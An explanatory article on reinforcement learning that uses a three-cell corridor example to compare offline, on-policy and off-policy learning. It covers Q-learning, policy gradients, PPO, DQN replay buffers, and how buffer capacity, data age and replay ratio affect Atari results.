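# Offline, on-policy and off-policy reinforcement learning: testing how well an algorithm learns from data apart from how well it explores

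## What a reinforcement learning agent learns from

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward in an environment such as a video game, a simulated robot or a conversation. Most other machine learning starts from an existing training set, so researchers can compare two algorithms by training both on the same examples. A reinforcement learning agent usually collects its own examples by acting. Two algorithms running in the same game therefore soon have different experience to learn from, and the final score of each depends on both the experience it found and how well it learned from it.

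Researchers classify reinforcement learning methods by where their data come from. An on-policy agent learns only from data generated by its current behaviour, an off-policy agent also reuses older data, and an offline agent learns from a fixed dataset that it cannot add to. Because an offline agent cannot influence its data, some researchers have proposed using the offline setting to measure learning separately from exploration, which means choosing actions to obtain informative new data. Whether this works depends on how an agent turns experience into behaviour, which a very small example can show.

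### A corridor with two exits

For example, an agent might move through a corridor of three cells, numbered 1 to 3 from left to right, with an exit at each end. The agent starts in cell 1 and can step left or right. The left exit is one step away and gives a reward of 2, and the right exit is three steps away and gives 10. All other steps give no reward, and an episode (one run from start to finish) ends at either exit.

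The cell the agent stands in is the state, the step it takes is the action, and the amount it receives is the reward. A transition is one record of experience, made up of a state, an action, a reward and the next state: "cell 3, right, 10, exit" is a transition. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state, and it may involve chance. Theorists call this setup a Markov decision process, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. The agent starts without a map, so it has to leave through an exit to find out the reward there.

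The agent tries to maximise the return, the sum of the rewards in an episode with later rewards counting for less. A reward that arrives *t* steps from now is multiplied by γ to the power *t*, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, leaving by the left exit returns 2, while walking straight to the right exit returns 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. The best policy is therefore to go right in every cell.

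### Q-values and the Q-learning update

Many algorithms work by estimating how good each action is. The Q-value of an action is the total future reward to expect from taking it in a given state and following a particular policy afterwards:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots \;\middle|\; \text{take } a \text{ in } s,\ \text{then follow } \pi \,\right]$$

The Q-value of a step depends on the policy the agent follows afterwards. If the agent steps right from cell 1 and then always goes left, it leaves by the near exit two steps later than if it had gone left immediately, so the Q-value of that first step is 0.81 × 2 = 1.62. If it always goes right afterwards, the same first step has a Q-value of 8.1.

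For the best possible policy the Q-values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

$$Q^{*}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^{*}(s',a') \,\right]$$

In words, the value of an action is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. In the corridor, we can calculate these values backwards from the right exit. Going right is worth 10 in cell 3, 0.9 × 10 = 9 in cell 2, and 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 in cell 1. An agent with these values needs no further planning, since it can take the action with the highest Q-value in each cell.

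Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, turns the equation into a procedure for an agent without a map. After each transition it moves the old estimate part of the way towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted best estimate for the next state:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \,\right]$$

The step size α sets how far the estimate moves. Suppose the agent has recorded two episodes, one straight to the left exit and one straight to the right. All its estimates start at zero, α is 0.5, and it goes through the four transitions repeatedly in the order they happened.

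| Passes through the data | Cell 1, left | Cell 1, right | Cell 2, right | Cell 3, right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.00 | 2.25 | 7.50 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.01 | 4.50 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 2.53 | 6.19 | 9.38 |
| Without limit | 2.00 | 8.10 | 9.00 | 10.00 |

The reward of 10 travels back one cell per pass. In cell 1, left still looks better after three passes and right looks better after four, even though the data have not changed.

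The Q-learning update does not depend on why the agent took the action, because one can compute the learning target without considering how the experience came about (Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi, 2020, *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*). This makes Q-learning an off-policy method, which can in principle learn from experience collected by any policy. Other algorithms do not use Q-values. The policy-gradient methods that Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) describe in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* adjust the policy's own parameters to raise the return of sampled episodes. In their basic form, they need new episodes from the current policy for every adjustment.

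### Neural networks in place of tables

The corridor has six state–action pairs, so a table can hold every estimate. A video game has far too many possible screens for a table, so deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network that takes in the state and outputs a Q-value for each action. DQN, the deep Q-network that became a standard agent for Atari games, trains its weights θ to shrink the gap between $Q_\theta(s,a)$ and the target $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\theta'}(s',a')$ over batches of stored transitions. Here θ′ is an older copy of the weights, which the algorithm keeps fixed for a set number of steps so that the target does not shift with every update. A network can generalize from one screen to similar screens it was not trained on, but an update for one state also alters the estimates for others. The agent has to compress its experience into a deep model, which is harder than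 filling in a table. Berseth (2025) starts from this complication in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?* According to Levine and colleagues, the usual approximations also break the assumptions behind the proofs that Q-learning converges, though the work they cite suggests that large networks tend to converge in practice.

### Learning from one's own estimates

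The Q-learning target combines the observed reward with the agent's current estimate of the next state's value. Using the agent's own estimates in the training target is called bootstrapping. An algorithm could avoid bootstrapping by waiting for each episode to end and averaging the returns that followed each action, but bootstrapping can combine parts of different episodes. Suppose that episodes can also start in cell 2 and that the data contains only two episodes. In one, the agent steps from cell 1 to cell 2, turns back and leaves by the left exit. In the other, it starts in cell 2 and leaves by the right exit. A learner that averages returns values going right from cell 1 at 1.62, less than the 2 it saw for going left, so it goes left. Q-learning estimates that cell 2 is worth 9, so it values the same step at 8.1 and goes right, along a route that no recorded episode followed from start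 to finish.

Errors spread by the same mechanism, and they can grow when it is combined with function approximation. For example, suppose a model with a single weight *w* values one state at *w* and the next at 2*w*, and every reward is zero, so the correct value of *w* is zero. With γ = 0.9 and a step size of 0.1, each update on the transition between the two states multiplies *w* by 1.08, because raising the first estimate raises its own target even more. If the data also contain the transition from the second state to the end of the episode, each update on it cuts *w* by 40 per cent, and the estimates shrink to zero. An agent following its own policy through both states would record both transitions. A dataset from another source may contain many of the first and none of the second, so the stability of the learning rule can depend on which transitions are in the data.

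### The loop between policy and data

In online learning, the policy determines which transitions the agent collects, and the agent uses those transitions to update the policy. Suppose the agent starts again in cell 1 with all its estimates at zero and breaks ties by a coin flip. If the first flip sends it left, it gets a reward of 2, and its estimate for going left rises to 1. If it always takes the action with the highest estimate, it will then go left forever, recording the same transition each time.

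The usual remedy is to make the agent vary its actions. Under the ε-greedy rule, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives as the simple method of exploration, the agent takes a random action with probability ε and the best-known action otherwise. With ε = 0.1, our agent steps right from cell 1 one time in twenty. It has no estimates yet for cells 2 and 3, so it chooses left or right there with equal probability, and its chance of walking straight to the right exit is 1 in 80 per episode. But if it happens to step left on its first visit to cell 2, bootstrapping gives that action a value of 0.45, because it leads to a cell from which the agent can collect 2. Left is then the best-known action in cell 2 as well, so the chance of a straight walk to the right exit falls to 1 in 800, making the data that would correct the policy ten times rarer.

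The loop can also correct mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues call it a virtuous cycle, in which the agent chooses actions it expects to bring high reward and uses the results to correct its estimates. This works best when the estimates are too high. If the agent overestimates an action's value, it will take the action, receive less reward than expected and lower the estimate. Estimates that are too low aren't corrected this way, because the agent avoids those actions. The general issue is coverage, meaning how fully the data contain the states and actions that a good policy would visit. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) raises the question of what guarantees that data collected with the current policy, as in most of the field's algorithms, are sufficient to improve that policy.

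### One score, two possible causes

Two agents can both finish training with a score of 2, measured with exploration switched off, for different reasons. One, the narrow agent, never reached the right exit. Its estimates are reasonable given its data, in which only the left exit gave any reward. The other, the undertrained agent, reached the right exit once, but its training stopped after the third pass in the table above, when left still looked better. More exploration would help the narrow agent, and a fourth pass through the same four transitions would fix the undertrained one. Someone who sees only the two scores can't tell which agent needs more exploration and which needs more training.

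An evaluator who knows enough about the environment can split an agent's shortfall into a part due to exploration and a part due to exploitation. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (Grams, Betz and colleagues, 2025) does this for language models exploring mazes and grids of rooms. It computes the return that a perfect decision-maker could obtain using only the agent's records. The exploration gap is the best return the environment allows minus this computed return, and the exploitation gap is the computed return minus what the agent actually earned. With discounted returns, both corridor agents fall short by 8.1 − 2 = 6.1. The narrow agent's shortfall is all exploration gap, because even a perfect decision-maker with its records would know of nothing better than 2. The undertrained agent's shortfall is all exploitation gap, because a perfect decision-maker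 could obtain the full 8.1 from its records.

A worked example in the same paper shows that an agent's score can get worse even as its knowledge improves. The agent first misses 6 points of reward, all because it lacks information. In its next episode it tries an unfamiliar route and misses 12 points, 3 because it still lacks information and 9 because it gave up reward along the way. However, the method needs that perfect decision-maker, and Grams and colleagues acknowledge that finding one is intractable in many environments. They could compute theirs because they had designed small, deterministic worlds for the purpose.

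### Two meanings of "exploitation"

The word "exploitation" has two uses in this literature. The older one comes from the bandit problem, in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts and must decide at each turn whether to play the machine that has paid best so far or try another. Exploitation here means playing the best machine so far, which uses a turn that could have gone to exploration. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* follows this use and defines exploitation as choosing the action that currently seems best.

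When Agarwal and colleagues write about an algorithm's ability to exploit experience, they mean how good a policy it can learn from data already collected. Exploiting data in this sense doesn't leave an agent with less time to explore. The narrow agent constantly exploits in the bandit sense, taking the action that looks best to it, but it has collected no data worth exploiting. The undertrained agent also takes the action that looks best to it, but it misjudges which action is best. The exploitation gap of Grams and colleagues can reflect either meaning of exploitation. It opens when an agent knowingly gives up reward to explore, as in their worked example, and also when an agent fails to learn the right lesson from its data. From here on, "exploitation of data" means the skill of turning collected data into a good policy.

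### The proposal: hold the data fixed

Agarwal and colleagues advocated offline learning as a way to test how well an algorithm learns from data separately from how well it explores, and they tried it on the stored experience of Atari-playing agents. An experimenter gives several learners the same fixed dataset, doesn't let them collect more, and then runs the finished policies in the environment to measure the reward each earns. This doesn't require a perfect decision-maker. In the corridor, the learner that averages returns and the Q-learner received the same two episodes. The first went left and scored 2, while the Q-learner went right and scored 8.1. Neither had collected the data, so the difference must come from how they learned.

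If the dataset held only exits to the left, the same two learners would tie because neither would have any data about the 10, and the experimenter couldn't tell which learner is better. Levine and colleagues treat exploration as outside an offline algorithm's scope because it may be impossible to discover the rewarding parts of the environment if the data contain no transitions from them. They then assume that the dataset covers those parts well enough. In a footnote, they add that they knew of no non-trivial condition on a dataset that would guarantee a near-optimal policy from any offline algorithm.

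## How each setting collects, stores and reuses data

The fixed-data comparison only works for algorithms that can learn from data they did not collect. Some can't because of the rule they use to update the policy. That rule also determines how long an online agent can keep using its own old data.

### On-policy learning: the policy gradient

A policy-gradient agent has a policy with adjustable parameters θ, usually the weights of a neural network that outputs a probability for each action. The basic algorithm, as Levine and colleagues set it out, repeats four steps:

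1. The agent plays a batch of episodes with its current policy and records them.
2. For each recorded action, it adds up the discounted rewards that followed and subtracts a baseline, such as the average return. The difference is the advantage, which is positive if the action turned out better than usual.
3. It changes θ once, so that actions with a positive advantage become more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely.
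4. It deletes the batch and goes back to step 1.

The agent never stores more than one batch, and each transition contributes to a single update. The update follows an estimate of the gradient, the direction in which a small change of θ raises the expected return *J* fastest:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, \hat{A}_t\right]$$

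Here τ is an episode and Â is the estimated advantage. The average is over the episodes that the current policy would produce. An agent without a model of its environment can't calculate this average exactly, so it estimates it by playing some episodes and averaging over them. The sample contains good and bad episodes in the right proportions only if the current policy generated it.

Suppose the corridor agent has a real choice only in cell 1 and always walks right afterwards, so that going left returns 2 and going right returns 8.1. An earlier policy went left nine times out of ten and recorded nine episodes to the left and one to the right. The current policy picks each direction half the time. Without a baseline, each episode pushes the policy towards the action taken, in proportion to the return, because the other factor in the formula has the same size for both actions when the odds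 are even. The old episodes push 9 × 2 = 18 to the left and 8.1 to the right, so the update makes the better action less likely. Ten fresh episodes, five in each direction, would push 10 to the left and 40.5 to the right. Subtracting the old episodes' average return as a baseline would make the update favour the better action in this case, but the step would still be little more than a third of the size that the fresh episodes would give.

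### Importance weights

An agent can correct the mismatch by giving each old episode a weight: the probability that the current policy would produce it, divided by the probability that the behaviour policy π_β (the one that collected the data) would. The weight and the corrected gradient are

$$w(\tau) = \prod_t \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad \nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\beta}\left[w(\tau)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, \hat{A}_t\right]$$

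The probability of an episode also depends on the starting state and on how the environment responds to each action. These factors are the same under both policies and cancel, so the weight depends only on the two policies' probabilities for the recorded actions. In the corridor, an old episode to the left gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 and the episode to the right gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. The weighted forces are then 10 to the left and 40.5 to the right, the same as for the fresh episodes.

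The match is exact because the old sample happened to contain one episode to the right, which is the expected number. There is a 35 per cent chance that ten episodes from the old policy contain none. Using the weights to estimate the current policy's average return gives the right answer on average, but the estimate can be badly wrong in any one sample. The true average return is 5.05. A sample with no episode to the right gives 1.11, and a sample with two gives 8.99, which is more than any policy can earn in this corridor.

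Longer episodes make this worse, because an episode's weight is the product of the probability ratios at all its steps. If the current policy is 10 per cent more likely than the old one to take each of 100 recorded actions, the episode's weight is about 13,800. If it is 10 per cent less likely, the weight is about 0.00003. A few episodes then dominate the average. Levine and colleagues describe two standard remedies. One is to divide the weights by their sum, which reduces the variance but adds some bias. The other is to weight each reward without the ratios for later actions, since those actions cannot have influenced it. They write that in many practical problems the variance is still too high for the estimates to be useful. Reweighting also cannot correct for actions that the behaviour policy never took, because the data contain no record of them.

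### PPO: a few passes, then the bin

Collecting a new batch for every single update is wasteful. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, gets several updates out of each batch:

1. Several copies of the agent run the current policy side by side for a fixed number of steps.
2. The agent estimates an advantage for every recorded action, with the help of a second network that predicts returns.
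3. It splits the batch into minibatches and updates the policy on each, and it goes through the whole batch several times.
4. It deletes the batch, and the updated policy collects the next one.

In the Atari experiments of Schulman and colleagues, eight copies of the game ran for 128 steps each, giving 1,024 transitions. The agent went through these three times in minibatches of 256, making 12 updates. On a set of simulated robot tasks, it collected 2,048 transitions and went through them ten times in minibatches of 64, making 320 updates.

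From the second update onwards, the policy differs from the one that collected the batch. PPO corrects for this with the ratio for one action at a time, $r_t(\theta) = \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) / \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)$, and so avoids the long product. A single ratio accounts for the new policy choosing differently in a given state, but not for its reaching different states in the first place. The error is small while the two policies are close, and PPO removes the incentive for them to drift apart by clipping the ratio:

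$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t[\ell_t], \qquad \ell_t = \begin{cases} \hat{A}_t \cdot \min(r_t(\theta),\, 1+\epsilon) & \text{if } \hat{A}_t \geq 0 \\ \hat{A}_t \cdot \max(r_t(\theta),\, 1-\epsilon) & \text{if } \hat{A}_t < 0 \end{cases}$$

For example, if ε = 0.2 and the old policy chose an action with probability 0.5, a positive advantage means that raising the probability improves the objective only until the probability reaches 0.6. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability improves the objective only until it reaches 0.4. When the probability has moved in the wrong direction, the objective still counts the full loss, so later updates can reverse the move.

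Schulman and colleagues tested how much the clipping matters on seven robot tasks, with three runs on each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1. The average was 0.82 with ε = 0.2. With no limit on the ratio, it was −0.39, because training on one task left the policy far worse than random. So reusing even 2,048 transitions ten times can move a policy so far from the one that collected them that the ratio alone can't safely correct for the difference.

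### Off-policy learning: DQN and its replay buffer

Q-learning doesn't need these weights. Once the agent has taken an action, the reward and the next state depend only on the environment. The target uses the learner's own estimates to choose the best next action, so it doesn't depend on what the collector did next or how likely the collector was to choose the recorded action. The target for stepping right from cell 1 is the same whether a random policy, an expert or a faulty sensor caused the step.

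Off-policy actor-critic methods, which train a policy network alongside the Q-network, can also learn from data collected by other policies. They compute the target with an action that the current policy would take in the next state, rather than the recorded one.

The collector still affects learning because it determines which state–action pairs are updated and how often. In a table, seeing a transition rarely mostly slows learning for its own entry, whereas in a neural network, frequent transitions can outweigh rare ones.

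DQN, the Atari agent, applies Q-learning to a replay buffer, a store of its past transitions. With the settings that Agarwal and colleagues list for their Atari runs, it works as follows:

1. The agent takes four actions under the ε-greedy rule and adds the four transitions to the buffer.
2. If the buffer already holds a million transitions, the new ones overwrite the oldest.
3. The agent draws 32 transitions at random from the buffer and makes one update to its Q-network.
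4. After every 2,000 updates, it copies the network's weights into the frozen copy that supplies the targets. Then it goes back to step 1.

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), which introduced DQN, gives the replay buffer as the reason for choosing Q-learning. The buffer holds actions chosen with earlier weights, so the agent has to learn off-policy. The buffer also stabilises learning. Consecutive screens of a game are nearly identical, and random sampling mixes them with older experience, so an update doesn't use only the last second of play.

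The simplest scheme draws every transition with equal probability. In *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015), the agent replays a transition more often if it is likely to learn more from it. Each transition $i$ has a priority $p_i$, and *Experience Replay with Random Reshuffling* (2025) gives its probability of being drawn as $P(i) = p_i / \sum_k p_k$, which is uniform when all priorities are equal.

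An off-policy learner can use data from an older policy, so it can save time by collecting and learning at the same time. The robot-navigation system in *FlashNav* (2026) keeps a separate copy of the policy for collecting data. The copy starts gathering the next round of transitions before the learner starts updating on the current one, and it receives the new weights at the end of each cycle. This overlap would not suit a basic policy-gradient agent, which needs episodes from its current policy and would always be getting them from an older one.

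### Offline learning: a fixed dataset

1. The experimenter obtains a dataset of transitions. One behaviour policy or many may have collected it, and nobody needs to know their action probabilities.
2. The learner draws batches from the dataset and makes updates. It adds nothing and deletes nothing.
3. The experimenter runs the learned policy in the environment to measure its return. These episodes do not go into the dataset.

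Offline learning can use the same update as DQN. Levine and colleagues write Q-learning as a general loop in which the agent collects *S* transitions, adds them to a buffer and makes *G* updates. Watkins's original method has *S* = 1, *G* = 1 and a buffer that holds a single transition. DQN as described above has *S* = 4, *G* = 1 and a buffer that holds a million. Filling the buffer in advance and setting *S* to 0 makes the algorithm offline. Levine and colleagues warn that many methods that can run this way do not learn well.

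In offline reinforcement learning, "no interaction" refers only to training. In each run, the offline Atari agents of Agarwal and colleagues were evaluated in the live game for at least 200 rounds of 125,000 steps, or at least 25 million steps in total, but none of these steps supplied a training target.

### How often each transition is used

The Atari runs of Agarwal and colleagues lasted 200 million frames per game. The agent chose an action once every four frames and the game repeated it in between, so a run produced 50 million transitions. At one update per four transitions, that makes 12.5 million updates. Each update used 32 transitions, for a total of 400 million draws, so the agent used each transition eight times on average. *Prioritized Experience Replay* gives the same figure for the original DQN. In general,

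$$\text{average uses per transition} = \text{replay ratio} \times \text{batch size}$$

where the replay ratio is the number of updates per transition collected, here 0.25. Ratios of four or more are now common in the best agents, according to *Scalable Strategies for Continual Learning with Replay* (2025). With batches of 32, a ratio of four would mean 128 uses.

DQN uses each transition about eight times on average, but the number varies over the run. It starts learning when the buffer holds 20,000 transitions. While the buffer is still filling, DQN samples from a smaller pool, so it uses the earliest transitions about 31 times on average. Later transitions stay in the buffer while the next million arrive, which is 2 per cent of the run, and are used about eight times. The last few before training stops are hardly used.

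An offline agent that makes the same 12.5 million updates on the same 50 million transitions also uses each one eight times on average, with the same expected number of uses for every transition. However, its batches combine different transitions from the online agent's. The online agent's first batch comes from a nearly random policy. The offline agent's first batch of 32 contains, on average, 16 transitions from the second half of DQN's training, after DQN had received millions of updates. Near the end of training, the online agent learns only from its most recent 2 per cent of experience, while fewer than one in 32 of the offline agent's draws comes from that stretch. An offline agent can therefore do better or worse than the online one for reasons unrelated to the amount of reuse. Agarwal and colleagues also trained offline agents for five times as many updates, which raises the average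 to 40 uses.

PPO used each transition three times on Atari and ten times on the robot tasks, compared with eight times for DQN. The age of the data, rather than the amount of reuse, separates on-policy from off-policy learning. On the robot tasks, PPO never learned from a transition more than 2,048 steps old, whereas DQN's buffer goes back a million steps.

In *Collect & Infer*, Riedmiller, Springenberg and colleagues (2021) describe the history of data-efficient reinforcement learning as a move towards more data reuse. Early online agents used each data point once. Agents with a replay buffer then learned repeatedly from part of their experience, and later methods stored all of it and made it available to every update. They argue that this reuse brought large gains while researchers neglected how to collect the data, and they propose treating collection and learning as separate but connected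 processes. The offline setting also separates the two, but includes only the learning process.

### Two distinctions that the names blur

"On-policy" and "off-policy" describe which policies' data an update can use, while "online" and "offline" describe whether the agent keeps collecting data. DQN learns off-policy, but Agarwal and colleagues call it an online algorithm because it alternates between improving its policy and using that policy to collect more data.

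The online/offline and on-policy/off-policy distinctions are partly dependent, because an offline learner needs an update that can use another policy's data. Even if the dataset came from the learner's starting policy, the first update changes that policy, and all the data then comes from an earlier version. A strictly on-policy method could therefore make only one valid update from a fixed dataset.

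Researchers use these names inconsistently. The thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) points out that "off-policy", "batch" and "offline" can all describe learning from data collected beforehand. However, off-policy algorithms often collect more data as well, and some researchers write "fully off-policy" when the algorithm collects none. "Batch" is the most confusing of the three because it can also refer to an algorithm that uses one batch, updates its policy and then collects another. According to Levine and colleagues, Lange, Gabel and Riedmiller introduced "pure batch" and "growing batch" in 2012 to distinguish the two. Pure batch learning is what most people now call offline learning.

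### Growing batches and few deployments

In growing-batch learning, the agent collects data in a few large batches. A fixed policy gathers each batch, the learner adds it to all the earlier ones, and an off-policy algorithm trains a new policy on the pooled data to collect the next batch. *Knowledge Transfer from Teachers to Learners in Growing-Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Emedom-Nnamdi, Friesen and colleagues, 2023) describes this cycle and gives clinical trials and self-driving cars as examples, where changing the policy after every few transitions would be impractical or unsafe. People can also check each new policy between batches, before they let it act.

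Other papers describe nearly the same setting in different terms. *Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) calls it the multi-batch setting and stresses that the agent must avoid running a bad policy for a whole round, so it has to explore carefully. In *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the logs of an existing control system train a first policy, whose own logs train a second, and so on.

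Exploration matters again when a policy trained on one batch of data is used to collect the next. In *Iterative Batch Reinforcement Learning via Safe Diversified Model-based Policy Search*, Najib, Depeweg and Swazinna (2024) work on industrial control, where a policy usually has to stay close to the behaviour in its data. Running the policy produces new data anyway, so they add a term to the training objective that favours diverse policies, to make the next batch more informative. This complicates comparisons between algorithms, because two learners that start from the same logs have the same data only for the first round. After that, each learns from data its own policy collected.

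*Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization* (2020) proposes counting deployments, the number of times the data-collecting policy changes during training, which gives a measure of how far a method is from offline learning. If every update counts as a new policy, the DQN run above makes 12.5 million deployments of four transitions each. PPO's Atari runs lasted 10 million steps, which at 1,024 steps per batch comes to about 9,800 deployments. Few-deployment learning aims to start from a random policy and use only a few deployments.

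Collecting more data with the same policy is a poor substitute for being able to change the policy. In *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) study how many deployments an agent needs to find a near-optimal policy if each can gather a large batch. For one well-studied class of environments, they prove lower bounds on that number and give algorithms that reach them. In a long corridor with an exit near the start, for example, a random policy seldom gets far, even over many episodes. A second policy can use the data to walk straight to the farthest cell reached and explore from there.

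### Offline training followed by online training

An agent can also train on existing data first and start collecting afterwards. Agarwal and colleagues list this kind of pretraining as one use of offline learning. Emedom-Nnamdi and colleagues first train a policy to copy a teacher's actions, then improve it in growing-batch cycles. The copied policy may be good while its Q-values are poor, especially for actions the teacher never took. A few updates towards actions with overestimated values can then erase most of what the policy learned from the teacher. To prevent this, they penalize the policy for moving away from the initial policy, or from the one used in the previous cycle, and fade out the penalty as training goes on. Such an agent's final score again reflects both its learning and its exploration, since part of its data depended on its own choices.

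The table compares the main settings, with the numbers of uses taken from the Atari and robot-task runs described above.

| Setting | Who acts during training | What the learner keeps | When it discards data | Average uses per transition | What the update assumes about the data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic policy gradient (on-policy) | The current policy | One batch | After one update | 1 | The current policy collected them |
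| PPO (on-policy) | The current policy, held fixed for each batch | One batch | After a few passes | 3 (Atari), 10 (robot tasks) | A policy close to the current one collected them, with known action probabilities |
| DQN (off-policy) | The current policy, with random actions mixed in | The last million transitions | When newer transitions overwrite them | 8 | Any policy may have collected them |
| Growing batch | A fixed policy, replaced after each large batch | Usually all batches so far | Usually never | Depends on the number of updates | Any policy may have collected them |
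| Offline DQN | Nobody; the learned policy acts only in evaluation | The whole dataset, 50 million transitions | Never | 8, or 40 in the longer runs | Any policy may have collected them, and they cover what the learned policy will need |

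## Design choices that enter an online agent's score

Anyone who runs a DQN agent must choose how much experience to store, which transitions to delete, how to draw batches, how often to update and how to explore. These choices, as well as the algorithm, affect what data the agent learns from.

| Choice | Common setting | Effect on the data | Effect on the learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capacity | One million transitions | A larger buffer keeps rare events and old behaviour for longer | A new transition waits longer for its first use |
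| Eviction | Delete the oldest first | Determines which experience survives | Estimates for states no longer in the buffer can drift |
| Sampling rule | Uniform | Changes the mix in each batch | Transitions drawn often outweigh the rest |
| Replay ratio | 0.25 for DQN on Atari | A lower ratio means more transitions from each version of the policy | A higher ratio means more updates per transition and a greater risk of overfitting |
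| Random-action rate and schedule | Starts high, then falls | More random actions reach more state–action pairs, but can cut good episodes short | The network spends more of its updates on poor actions |
| Action noise | Small random changes to a motor command | Widens the range of recorded commands | Estimates cover more commands, with fewer examples of each |
| Exploration bonus | None in basic DQN | Draws the agent towards unfamiliar states | Changes the reward that the Q-values estimate |

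Each setting also affects later data indirectly, by changing the policy that collects it. Even the sampling rule does this, although it adds nothing to the buffer itself.

### Random actions, noise and bonuses

The schedule for random actions can greatly change the contents of a buffer. Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026), in *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators*, ran DQN for four million steps on a simplified version of the Atari game Breakout. The probability of a random action fell from 1 to 0.01 over the first 400,000 steps. If the decline was linear, the agent took about 202,000 random actions in those steps and 36,000 in the rest of the run. Spreading the same decline over the whole run would give about two million random actions, more than eight times the original total.

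The buffer's capacity also affects how much of its data comes from random actions. The buffer in this run could hold a million transitions, and at step 400,000 about half of those it held came from random actions. By step 1.4 million it had deleted all of these, and only about one in a hundred of the newer transitions was random.

An exploration schedule that helps on one task may not help on another. In preliminary tests on three tasks for *A Deeper Look at Experience Replay*, Zhang and Sutton (2017) found that neither an initial period of random actions nor a falling exploration rate helped, so they kept the rate at 0.1 throughout.

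Robots need a different method because a motor command is a continuous number. The agent usually adds random noise to the command or draws it from a probability distribution. More randomness makes the data cover a wider range of commands, further from the current behaviour, but a walking robot may then fall over so often that it records few examples of walking.

An exploration bonus is extra reward for reaching a state the agent has seldom visited, for example 1/√*n* on the *n*th visit. In the corridor, the first visit to cell 3 would get a bonus of 1, although the environment gives no reward there. The Q-values estimate reward plus bonus, so the bonus changes the learning target as well as the data. Stored bonuses also go out of date. The hundredth visit gets a bonus of 0.1, but the buffer may still contain the first visit with its bonus of 1.

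### Capacity, age and replay ratio

Enlarging a buffer usually changes two things at once: it holds more transitions, and its oldest ones come from an older policy. Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay*, set out to separate these effects. They define replay capacity as the number of transitions the buffer stores. The age of a transition is the number of gradient updates the learner has made since the agent collected it, and the age of the oldest policy is the age of the oldest transition in the buffer. The replay ratio links the two. For a full buffer,

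$$\text{age of oldest policy} = \text{capacity} \times \text{replay ratio}$$

DQN usually stores 1,000,000 transitions in its replay buffer and makes 0.25 updates per transition collected, so the oldest policy in the buffer is 1,000,000 × 0.25 = 250,000 updates old. If the capacity rises to ten million at the same ratio, the oldest policy becomes 2.5 million updates old. To keep its age at 250,000 updates, the agent has to collect ten times as many transitions per update, which lowers the ratio to 0.025.

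Fedus and colleagues varied capacity and age for a version of Rainbow, an agent that adds prioritized replay, multi-step returns, the Adam optimiser and C51 to DQN. C51 predicts the distribution of possible returns instead of their average. They ran each setting three times on each of 14 Atari games, except for two combinations that required too much play. The table gives the median percentage change in score from the default Rainbow, with the replay ratio in brackets.

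| Age of oldest policy (updates) | Capacity 0.1 million | 0.32 million | 1 million | 3.2 million | 10 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 million | −74.9 (250) | −76.6 (79) | −77.4 (25) | −72.1 (7.9) | −54.6 (2.5) |
| 2.5 million | −78.1 (25) | −73.9 (7.9) | −56.8 (2.5) | −16.7 (0.79) | +28.7 (0.25) |
| 250,000 | −70.0 (2.5) | −57.4 (0.79) | 0.0 (0.25) | +13.0 (0.079) | +18.3 (0.025) |
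| 25,000 | −31.9 (0.25) | +12.4 (0.079) | +16.9 (0.025) | not run | not run |

Scores mostly rise from left to right and from top to bottom. Fedus and colleagues conclude that more capacity helps and that data from recent policies generally help too. However, they gave every agent the same number of updates, so agents with a lower replay ratio also collected more data. With a capacity of one million, the agent in the bottom row collected a thousand times as many transitions as the agent in the top row, so its better score may come from fresher data or from more data.

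Comparing cells with the same replay ratio avoids this problem, because those agents played for the same length of time. At the usual ratio of 0.25, the change was −31.9 per cent with a capacity of 100,000, zero with one million and +28.7 per cent with ten million. So a larger buffer helped Rainbow, even though it contained older data. The gain is too large to be explained by chance variation among three runs, since its standard deviation was 6.5 percentage points when Fedus and colleagues resampled the runs. At a ratio of 0.025, though, increasing the capacity from one million to ten million raised the change only from +16.9 to +18.3 per cent.

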